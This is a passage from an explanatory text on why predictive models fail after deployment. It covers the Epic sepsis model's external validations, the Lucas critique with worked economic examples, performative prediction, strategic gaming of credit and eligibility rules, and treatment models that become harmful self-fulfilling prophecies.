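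Google changed the model again in October 2013. Lazer and his colleagues evaluated its estimates for the following flu season in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) denied that such problems are inherent in big data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, and hundreds adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

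The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time at Michigan, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet.

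Differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's don't explain the whole gap. The Michigan researchers also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and they defined sepsis differently. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

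The model's inputs had a similar timing problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that using antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the poor results. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them can look accurate while giving little warning, just as surgical ink helped the skin-cancer classifier.

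Two checks would have raised doubts about the model before any new hospital used it. Checking how the outcome was coded would have shown that the model predicted a billing code, while doctors wanted to know about an illness. Checking when the inputs were recorded would have shown that some appear only after a doctor suspects the illness. A trial at a few held-out hospitals, using their own definition of the illness and only scores from before treatment, would then have measured how much these problems reduced the model's accuracy.

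Later tests confirmed that the first version's performance varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to another University of Michigan article, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. TechTarget reported on a review of studies up to August 2025 that found an average AUC of 0.65.

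Epic released a second version in 2022 that can be tuned on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it in a 2026 study of 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits, and it did better at every site. We can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from local tuning, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

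The new results still depend on how the model was tested. They exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC was also lower at the two sites with more sepsis, though this may partly be because those hospitals have fewer obviously healthy patients, who are easy to rank.

Timing makes a larger difference. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis at some point in their stay. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients developed it. But sepsis followed within four hours for between 2% and 4% of high scores, so staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one such case.

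Even after local tuning, the threshold needed to flag 60% of sepsis patients varied greatly between sites. It was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it would have had to check its own patients to find out how many fewer.

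## Does a change of policy break the patterns a model has learned?

A hospital can check a model against its own patients, but a government choosing between policies has only data from the old policy, and people may behave differently under a new one.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this problem to criticise most of the policy analysis of his day, an argument now called the Lucas critique. He objected to the large statistical models that governments used both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. These models relied on reduced-form relationships, which are statistical patterns between observed variables that do not separate out the behaviour producing them. But a family decides how much to borrow partly by what it expects to earn, and a firm sets prices partly by what it expects its costs to be. If a new policy changes what people expect,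 it also changes their decisions and therefore the patterns in the data.

In Lucas's notation, the economy develops according to

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

where y describes the state of the economy, x is the policy instrument (an interest rate, for example), ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers describing how people respond. The policymaker follows a rule

x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)

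where λ holds the settings of the rule, such as how sharply a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, and η stands for random departures from it. The usual method was to estimate θ from past data, feed in a different path for x, and compare the results. Lucas objected that people choose their responses in the light of the rule, so θ depends on λ:

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

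A new policy therefore changes both x, which the usual method takes into account, and θ, which the usual method ignores. In Haavelmo's term, a relationship that changes in this way lacks autonomy. More data from the old policy would give a more precise estimate of the old θ but no information about the new one.

### Why 6% inflation does not buy 3% unemployment

Many models of the 1960s and 1970s contained a Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. Suppose that the true relationship, with everything in percent, is

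unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, because they mistake some of the general rise for stronger demand for their own products. For years the central bank has kept inflation close to 2%, and everyone expects 2%. In a year when inflation happens to be 1%, unemployment is 5.5%, and in a year when it happens to be 3%, unemployment is 4.5%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations fits a line to these records and gets

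unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits perfectly, so it seems that any government could get 3% unemployment by accepting 6% inflation. The table shows what happens if a government tries this and people take two years to expect the higher inflation.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Prediction of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
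| First year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Second year | 6% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Third year | 6% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Fourth year, old policy restored | 2% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

The intercept of the fitted line is 5 plus half of expected inflation, so it rises from 6 to 8 when expected inflation rises from 2% to 6%. If people come to expect the central bank's target rate, λ, the intercept becomes 5 + 0.5λ, which is a simple case of θ(λ). For the economist this is a concept shift, because 6% inflation goes with 3% unemployment in the first year and 5% in the third. The first year is the worst time to evaluate the model, because its prediction is exactly right then and becomes wrong only as expectations adjust.

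In Lucas's own version of the example, the slope can change too. Sellers see the price of their own product before they know what has happened to prices in general. If the price is higher than they expected, they have to guess how much of the difference is specific to their product, since only that part is a reason to produce more. The best guess is the fraction

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the product's price relative to other prices, and σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, sellers respond to half of any surprise. If erratic policy makes σ² nine times as large as τ², they respond to only a tenth, and surprise inflation raises output by a fifth as much as before. A government that kept using surprise inflation to create jobs would thus weaken the very pattern it was relying on.

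### A tax credit that works better because it ends

The old pattern can also lead a government to underestimate a policy's effect. Lucas examined estimates by the economists Hall and Jorgenson of how tax changes affect investment in equipment. Hall and Jorgenson treated every tax change as permanent. But some are meant to be temporary. An investment tax credit, for example, refunds part of the price of new equipment, and a government that uses one to fight a recession intends it to be temporary so that firms will buy equipment sooner.

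A simplified calculation shows why this matters. A firm buys a machine for $100, pays 14% a year to finance it, and after a year can sell what is left of it for 85% of the price of a new one. Using the machine for a year costs

$100 × 1.14 − $85 = $29.

With a permanent 10% credit, the firm pays $90 for the machine. Next year's buyers will also pay $90 for a new one, so the firm's used machine will sell for only $76.50. The year's use costs $102.60 − $76.50 = $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit expires before next year, the used machine will again sell for $85. The year's use then costs $17.60, a saving of $11.40, which is almost four times as large even though the credit is 10% in both cases.

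Lucas used the same rates of 14% and 15% in a fuller model in which the credit comes and goes. If it is absent for five years on average and then available for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. He expected the figure to be somewhat lower in reality, because his model lets firms adjust fully within a year. Estimating the effect of an actual credit requires knowing how long firms thought it would last, and data on the size of past credits don't include that.

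### Why forecasts for the next quarter mostly survive

Lucas thought these models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve. He attributed this to forecasters, who largely ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted the intercept of any equation that had been wrong in the same direction for several quarters. In the table above, the fitted line's prediction is 1 point too low in the second year. A forecaster who adds that point to the third year's prediction gets 4% instead of 3%, which halves the error. If the policy stays in place for a fourth year, adding the line's full third-year error of 2 points gives the correct figure, 5%.

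This does not help a minister who has to decide before the first year whether to try the policy. Lucas described the forecasters' practice as if θ took a small random step every quarter. One step does little harm to a forecast for the next quarter, but the steps add up, so the uncertainty grows without limit as the forecast looks further ahead.

Even next-quarter forecasts can fail if people understand a new policy at once. In Lucas's example, the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge. Households expect the loss to pass and cut their spending very little, so the share of after-tax income they spend rises immediately.

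### Decades of tests that found little

A relationship could in principle break down whenever policy changes, but the effect may be small. Past policies may have differed too little to matter, or people may form their expectations by habit and hardly notice the policy.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each one gave. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also reported numerous studies that counted against it for particular relationships, and added one of their own on the demand for money in the United Kingdom.

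These studies test for super exogeneity. An input to an equation is super exogenous if a researcher can estimate the equation's parameters without modelling the process that produces the input, and if those parameters stay the same when that process changes. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses it among the conditions for reliable policy analysis. To test for it, a researcher looks for a time when the input's behaviour clearly changed, perhaps because a central bank began to set interest rates differently, and checks whether the equation for the outcome changed as well. In the Phillips curve example, inflation is not super exogenous, because the intercept rises from 6 to 8 after the policy changes. In the British data, the equation for money demand passed the test.

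If a test is insensitive, passing it is weak evidence that an equation has stayed the same. A statistical test on a few decades of very noisy quarterly data could miss a substantial change, and much of the later dispute is about whether this happened.

### Were the theory-based models more stable?

Many economists responded to Lucas by building forward-looking models, in which decisions depend explicitly on expected inflation, income and interest rates. Their parameters are supposed to describe tastes and technology, which a change in monetary policy would not affect. Backward-looking models use only past values, so they should be more vulnerable to a change of policy.

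Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether the parameters of their models stayed the same after a change of policy, using American data from 1966 to 1997. Each model had one equation for inflation and one for output. They tested for a change in the parameters at October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy under its new chairman, Paul Volcker.

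The backward-looking model passed the test for constant parameters. If its parameters had been constant, there would have been a 35% chance of differences as large as those observed. The corresponding chance was below one in a hundred trillion for the simplest forward-looking model and 0.15% for a version in which shocks could persist.

That result counts against the forward-looking models, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The simplest model predicted so poorly that Estrella and Fuhrer could show a shift only in its intercepts. When they allowed for how the test behaves in small samples, the p-value for the version with persistent shocks rose from 0.15% to 11%. When they searched for a break at any date instead of assuming one in 1979, they also found one in the backward-looking model, in 1983, with a p-value of about 2%.

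They also fitted the models to data up to 1979 and used them to predict the following years. The backward-looking model's predictions of inflation had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual figures. But each prediction was for one quarter ahead and used the latest actual figures, and Lucas expected such models to do well at that task. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model could have predicted the effects of Volcker's policy in advance.

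Estrella and Fuhrer don't conclude that theory is useless. A forward-looking model can break because it misdescribes people's aims, their constraints or how they form expectations, even if its parameters are called "deep". Hurtado, in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, likewise notes that misspecification makes the parameters of modern theory-based models shift when policy changes.

### Is the effect small, or just hard to see?

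In real data, nobody knows for certain whether people's behaviour changed. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, avoided this problem by simulating economies in which the critique was true by construction, because the people in them looked ahead and understood the central bank's rule. He ran each economy for 120 quarters under one rule and another 120 under a second, basing both rules on estimates of what the Federal Reserve had done. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied a Chow test, a standard test of whether an equation's coefficients differ between two periods.

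He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. A test of this kind gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With a real change of policy in the middle of the data, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest 16%. The coefficients had changed, but by so little that the test rarely detected it. In the economy where it varied most, one measure of how long inflation persists ranged only from 0.72 to 0.90 across all the rules.

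The reason is that interest rates had only a weak effect on spending in these economies, as in most estimates from American data, so a different rule for interest rates gives people little cause to act differently. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect, detection rose to 45% in one case but remained below 20% in most. He also warned that a model that was stable across all the policies in the historical record could still be unsuitable for studying a policy unlike any of them.

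Two of his choices made instability harder to find. First, he left intercepts out of the equations. He acknowledged that a change in the central bank's inflation target would shift them, and called this an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described, but did not study it. In the Phillips curve example, the failure is entirely a shift in the intercept, so his experiment would have missed it.

Rudebusch's other choice was how strongly the central bank reacts to inflation. If inflation rises by 1 percentage point and the interest rate rises by less, borrowing becomes cheaper after inflation, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. One estimate he used implies that the Federal Reserve raised rates by only 0.81 points for each point that inflation rose before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. His method needs a stable economy, so he raised these figures to 1.1 and 2.1.

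Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, regard a central bank's move from a weak to a strong reaction to inflation as the main issue. In their simulated economy, the central bank's response to a point of inflation rises from 0.4 to 1.5. Under the weak response, expectations of inflation can partly fulfil themselves, and the economy has more than one possible path. The strong response leaves only one path and makes both output and inflation much steadier.

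This also changes the size of the errors that a backward-looking model makes. After the change of policy, the standard deviation of its errors fell from 1.55 to 0.65 for inflation and from 1.79 to 0.88 for output. The ordinary Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods, so it applies an average of the two to the calm period, overstates the uncertainty about the coefficients there, and misses real differences. When Lubik and Surico corrected for this, the test's detection rate rose from 9% to 45% for the change in the inflation equation and from 3% to 17% for output.

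Even the corrected test missed the change in the inflation equation more than half the time, mainly because there were only 82 quarters of data before the change and 61 after it. With 150 quarters in each period, it detected the change 78% of the time. But when policy responded strongly to inflation in both periods, with the response rising from 1.5 to 2.5, the test detected the change only 23% of the time with the shorter samples. Much of the disagreement with Rudebusch therefore depends on whether American policy before 1979 was weak enough to let inflation become self-reinforcing.

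Lubik and Surico also tested actual American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no instability in the equations for output and inflation, but the corrected test found instability in both and in the equation for the interest rate. They dated the breaks to 1980 for the interest rate, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

That order is what we would expect if policy changed first, but it doesn't prove that policy was responsible, because the economy may simply have suffered smaller shocks after the early 1980s. In their simulations, smaller shocks could account for steadier output and inflation, but not for the shorter bursts of inflation. This is a good argument that policy played a role, although they acknowledge that it depends on their model of the economy. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, describe how some of the economists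 whose models Lucas had attacked questioned whether his argument explained the 1970s, when high inflation and high unemployment occurred together.

The change in the size of the errors matters in its own right to anyone using the model. A forecaster who kept the old standard deviation after the change of policy would have given a range for inflation more than twice as wide as necessary. If a central bank became less strict, the same mistake would make the range far too narrow, even if the central forecast were still about right.

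### Predicting a new rule from old surprises

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), the economists Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a method that requires neither a fixed θ nor a complete theory of how people behave. Their main assumption is that policy affects people's decisions only through the current and future path they expect the policy instrument to take. Under this assumption, households and firms may care about next year's interest rate, but not about whether it results from a new rule or from an exception to the old one.

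If that is right, past exceptions contain information about new rules. Suppose that under the existing rule the central bank raises the interest rate by half a point for each point of inflation, and that an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points and the rate by 1. Past surprises also show that an unexpected increase of 1 point in the rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points. The government wants to know what would happen after the same oil shock if the rate rose by a full point for each point of inflation. Let s be the surprise increase that would produce this outcome under the old rule. The new rule requires the rise in the rate to equal the rise in inflation, so

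1 + s = 2 − 0.5s

and s is two thirds of a point. Under the new rule, inflation and the interest rate would both rise by about 1.67 points.

This example has only one period. With more periods, the researcher has to match the whole expected path of the interest rate, which requires evidence on surprises about the rate in later quarters as well as the current one. Researchers can identify few such surprises in the historical record, so the method usually reproduces a new rule only approximately. It also assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, which is more plausible for a moderate change in how a central bank reacts to shocks than for a radical one.

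The main assumption fails in Lucas's story about the sellers. How strongly they respond to a surprise in their own price depends on how erratic prices in general have been. A rule that made general prices steadier would change this response, even if the expected path of policy were the same. Someone using the method therefore has to judge whether the policy rule affects how people learn about the economy.

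### Could a flexible network learn how behaviour depends on policy?

Gupta and Imas trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict how a simulated New Keynesian economy would develop. In this standard type of economic model, firms look ahead but change their prices only slowly. The transformer's error was about a tenth of a linear model's, but it incorrectly predicted the course the economy takes over time after a shock.

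This is a serious fault when choosing a policy, even though the average error is low. A central bank wants to know how far inflation will rise after a shock and how soon it will fall, and a network can get this wrong while being accurate in most quarters.

Gupta and Imas also caution that they gave the network the economy's parameters and the shocks. If a model's inputs include the settings of the policy rule, and its training data cover enough different rules, it can in principle learn how θ depends on λ. The Lucas critique doesn't rule this out, and Lucas described estimating θ(λ) as the proper task. But a real forecaster doesn't observe the economy's parameters and can only infer its shocks. History also provides few examples of different rules. Estrella and Fuhrer considered just three possible changes in 32 years of American monetary policy, while a simulation can supply thousands of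 different rules.

### Which changes of policy are dangerous?

A change of policy leaves a pattern intact if no one's decisions come between the inputs and the outcome. A new way of paying hospitals will not change how an infection spreads through the body, but it may well change which patients get a billing code for sepsis. A model that predicts the illness is therefore less likely to become inaccurate after the change than one that predicts the code.

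Where decisions matter, the danger depends largely on whether people revise their expectations. A central bank that raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point, as it has done many times before, gives people no reason to think it has adopted a new rule. The old pattern should hold well enough after such a change, which economists call a modest intervention. But when inflation rises permanently from 2% to 6%, or a tax credit has a known expiry date, people can see that the future will differ from the past and have good reason to prepare for it.

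Keeping a new policy secret does not make the old model reliable. People will notice sooner or later that something has changed, and until they work out what it is, their reactions will be hard to predict. Lucas thought that economists could hope to forecast the effects of a rule that the public knows and understands, but not those of a series of unexplained decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

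The choice of inputs can also affect how well a model holds up after a policy change. Suppose a pension fund predicts retirements from people's ages, using data from a country where the state pension begins at 65. The model learns that many people retire at 65. A one-off payment of €100 to every pensioner would hardly disturb this pattern, but raising the pension age to 67 probably would. If the fund had instead used the number of years until a person can draw the pension, the predicted peak in retirements would move to 67 automatically. That would be right for people who had been waiting for the pension, but wrong for those who retired at 65 because their employment contracts ended then. The fund can't tell from the old data how many people are in each group, because the pension began and the contracts ended at the same age.

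## How do people and institutions react to a deployed model?

The pension fund had to predict how people would react to a new law, but people can also react to a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such reactions, describes a navigation app that finds the fastest way home from a concert. If much of the audience takes the recommended road, it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

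Performativity is a prediction's influence on the outcome or data it is about. People may respond to a forecast they have heard. Loan applicants may change what a model measures about them to get a better score, and this gaming usually makes the model less accurate. A doctor may use a prediction to choose a treatment, which changes the outcome even if the patient never hears of the model. Decisions based on a model can harm people while making the model look more accurate.

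### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. If someone published a forecast with enough authority and reach, people would change their economic behaviour in response, and so change the outcome. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

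*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and a 1954 answer to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the expected winner or rally them to the underdog. They showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast will come true when published.

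Take a beach car park that would be 80% full on a Saturday without any forecast. For each percentage point of crowding in the forecast, enough drivers stay away to lower the figure by 0.6 of a point. If p is the published forecast, the outcome is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

An attendant who privately expects the car park to be 80% full will be right. But if the local newspaper prints a forecast p, the car park will be 0.8 − 0.6p full. Printing 80% therefore makes the forecast wrong, because the car park will be only 32% full. Printing 32% the next week doesn't work either, because the car park will then be 61% full. A printed forecast of 50% will be right, because p = 0.5 solves p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

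The general proof uses the same idea. The forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, so the outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. The outcome minus the forecast is therefore at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, this difference must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

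Continuity can fail when a forecast triggers a decision. Suppose the council runs a free bus to the beach whenever the car park is forecast to be at least 60% full, and the car park is 30% full on days with a bus and 80% full on other days. No published forecast can be right, because any forecast below 60% leads to 80% and any other forecast leads to 30%. If the response came instead from drivers with different limits on how much crowding they would accept, the total would change more smoothly.

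Even if a correct forecast exists, the newspaper has to know R to find it. Its records from Saturdays without a forecast show how full the car park gets, but not how drivers respond to forecasts. If the editor wrongly believes that each percentage point of forecast crowding lowers actual crowding by 0.3 points, the newspaper will print 62% and the car park will be 43% full. A correct public forecast is often possible, but data from a time without forecasts can't reveal what it is, so Morgenstern's argument still partly holds.

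A correct forecast may also bring about a bad outcome. Imagine that if a central bank predicts that a share p of depositors will withdraw their money from a weak bank, the share who do so is

R(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The equation R(p) = p has three solutions, 0, 0.5 and 1. The central bank can correctly predict that nobody will withdraw, that half of the depositors will, or, in a self-fulfilling prophecy, that all of them will and the bank will fail. All three forecasts are perfectly accurate, so anyone choosing between them needs a reason other than accuracy.

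### Changing what the model measures

A person who knows how a model makes decisions may change their inputs to get a better result. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. In the standard version, a person with original inputs x chooses new inputs x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the value to that person of the decision the model would make, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing the inputs from x to x′.

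Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 60, a loan is worth $100 to each applicant, and raising a score by a point costs $10. Applicants will pay for up to 10 points, so everyone who starts between 50 and 59 moves to 60 and gets a loan. The lender can undo this by raising the cut-off to 70, which only people who started at 60 or above will find worth reaching. But someone who started at 62, whom the lender always wanted to accept, now has to spend $80 to get the same loan.

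Researchers call this kind of cost a social burden. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that rules designed for perfectly calculating applicants impose a heavier burden than rules based on many other assumptions about behaviour. The standard model of applicants' behaviour also predicts that everyone who can reach a cut-off will change just enough to meet it, which often doesn't happen.

When people change an input to a model, they may also improve the outcome it predicts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam that gets students to study and so learn something. By contrast, Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a model that uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a child will do as a student. Parents who find this out may simply buy books.

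Suppose there are 100 families with one child each, and half of the families have many books. In the families with books, 80% of the children graduate, compared with 40% in the others. Then 25 typical families from the second group buy books. If books have no effect on graduation, 50 of the 75 children who now have books at home will graduate, or 67%. The model's estimate of 80% is then too high, and the parents have caused a concept shift. If books account for the whole difference, 60 of the 75 will graduate. The estimate is then still correct, and the parents have only changed the mix of inputs.

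Choosing causal features therefore gives some protection against gaming, but not if people can falsify the data. A model that predicts heart disease from exercise may use a real cause but still rely on what patients tell their doctor. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

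Manipulation can involve large sums. In 2011 Camacho and Conover studied an eligibility rule for a government programme in Colombia, after local officials had learned how the rule worked. According to a summary by Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mentioned anecdotal evidence that people hid assets and even borrowed and lent children.

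Gaming occasionally improves a model's predictions, depending on who does it. If only parents who care a great deal about school bother to buy the books, the purchase gives the model new information about them. Predictions get worse if the people a lender most wants to refuse are the ones who can most easily change an input.

People can also act together to change what a model learns. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group that adds a rare signal, such as a hidden watermark, to its own training cases and gives those cases the label it wants. Let α be the group's share of the training data, and ξ the share of ordinary cases that would contain the signal anyway. If the firm then fits the best possible model, the chance that the signal produces the desired prediction for a new case is at least

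1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

If a group controls 1% of the data and marks all of it with a signal that occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary cases, about 99% of the cases with the signal are the group's own. This is why the group succeeds despite its small share of the dataset. Researchers have studied similar strategies for getting little-known artists more exposure on music services and for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

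### A phone app that people had reason to fool

Many digital lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limits. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report a field experiment that imitated these lenders. They believe it was the first experiment to give people a real incentive to game an algorithm that anticipates gaming.

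The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so each week the app offered participants a "challenge" with a cash reward. In some weeks it paid them regardless of what they did, so that the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In others it paid a randomly chosen rate for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. Later challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified a participant as, for example, having a high income or being intelligent.

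In the single-behaviour challenges, participants could more easily increase outgoing communications than incoming ones, and texts than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much the length varied. Paying participants for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, presumably to ask their contacts to ring. Some participants were much better than others at manipulating these measures, and those who considered themselves good with technology had an advantage.

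The researchers used these differences to build a rule that allows for gaming. In their theoretical model, moving a behaviour from its natural level x to x′ costs ½c(x′ − x)². If the rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, people keep changing it until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so

x′ = x + β/c.

If everyone had the same c, everyone would move by the same amount, and the lender could subtract it from every score. The problem is that people differ. Suppose the lender wants to know x, which has a variance of 1, and people's ease of gaming, 1/c, also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to x. A weight of β = 1 predicts perfectly in training, when nobody has a reason to game. After deployment, even if the lender corrects for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error is

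(1 − β)² + β⁴.

This equals 1 when β = 1. It is lowest, about 0.29, when β is about 0.59, although that weight would have had an error of 0.17 in training. As in anchor regression, the lender accepts a worse fit to the old data to get a smaller error after the shift, but here the lender's choice of β determines the size of the shift.

In the experiment, telling participants how a standard rule worked reduced its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). For the rule designed to account for gaming, the loss was 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The new rule thus reduced the loss from disclosure by 59%, but with a standard error of 18.7 points, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it.

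The app predicted people's traits poorly even before they tried to fool it. In the 2020 version of the paper, a dozen measures of phone use accounted for only about 2% of the variation in income, and about as little in intelligence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a rule than about how well phone use predicts their traits. The researchers also held focus groups on how to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with every participant, to imitate what borrowers would learn over time. This makes the result more relevant to a lender that has used its rule for years than to one that has just introduced it.

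### When a decision changes the outcome

Many organisations use a model to change the outcomes it predicts. Some American school districts estimate each student's chance of graduating so that they can help those at risk. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that accuracy is a paradoxical measure of such a model. If the model correctly gives 100 students a 40% chance of graduating without extra help, and 70 of them graduate with it, the model appears to be wrong by 30 percentage points, whereas it would have looked accurate if the district had helped no one.

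Kim and Perdomo distinguish between forecasting outcomes and steering people towards good ones. Let y be 1 if a student graduates and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the prediction. Someone who wants a good forecast minimises (ŷ − y)², while someone who wants more graduates minimises 1 − y, which doesn't include the prediction. Students can't change their past test scores in response to the model, so its inputs stay the same and only the outcome shifts.

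Decisions can also harm the people they affect. If a bank charges customers more interest because a model predicts that they are likely to default, the higher payments make default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could account for this by predicting the risk of default at each interest rate. They think it is harder to account for customers who change their payment habits to get a better score.

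### A harmful model that looks more accurate

Using a model to choose treatments can harm patients even if the model still predicts who will do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre reserves it for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

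Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months with or without the treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model learned survival rates of 70% and 40%. The model now recommends treatment only for patients whose predicted chance of surviving is at least 50%. The table also shows how well the model ranks survivors above patients who die, measured by the AUC with ties counting as half.

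| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |
| Patients the model expects to survive | 70 | 20 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Patients with fast-growing tumours | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.65 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the difference between the two groups has grown. The patients predicted to die now die more often, which makes the model's predictions look correct. In the last row, the centre treats equally few patients and nobody dies as a result. But to choose that policy, the centre has to know how much radiotherapy helps each group, and it can't learn that from the survival rates of patients who all received it.

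Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting. They assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the hospital now treats patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats those it expects to survive, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. Whether patients gain or lose then depends on the old policy.

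| New policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A useful model may therefore seem to be failing. Suppose that 20 of 100 high-risk patients and 5 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack if nobody received a preventive drug. If doctors give the drug to the high-risk group and halve its heart attacks, the model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. If a hospital withdrew the model for that reason, 10 more of these patients would have heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say this might explain the Epic sepsis model's poor result at Michigan, but they offer no evidence that it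 does.

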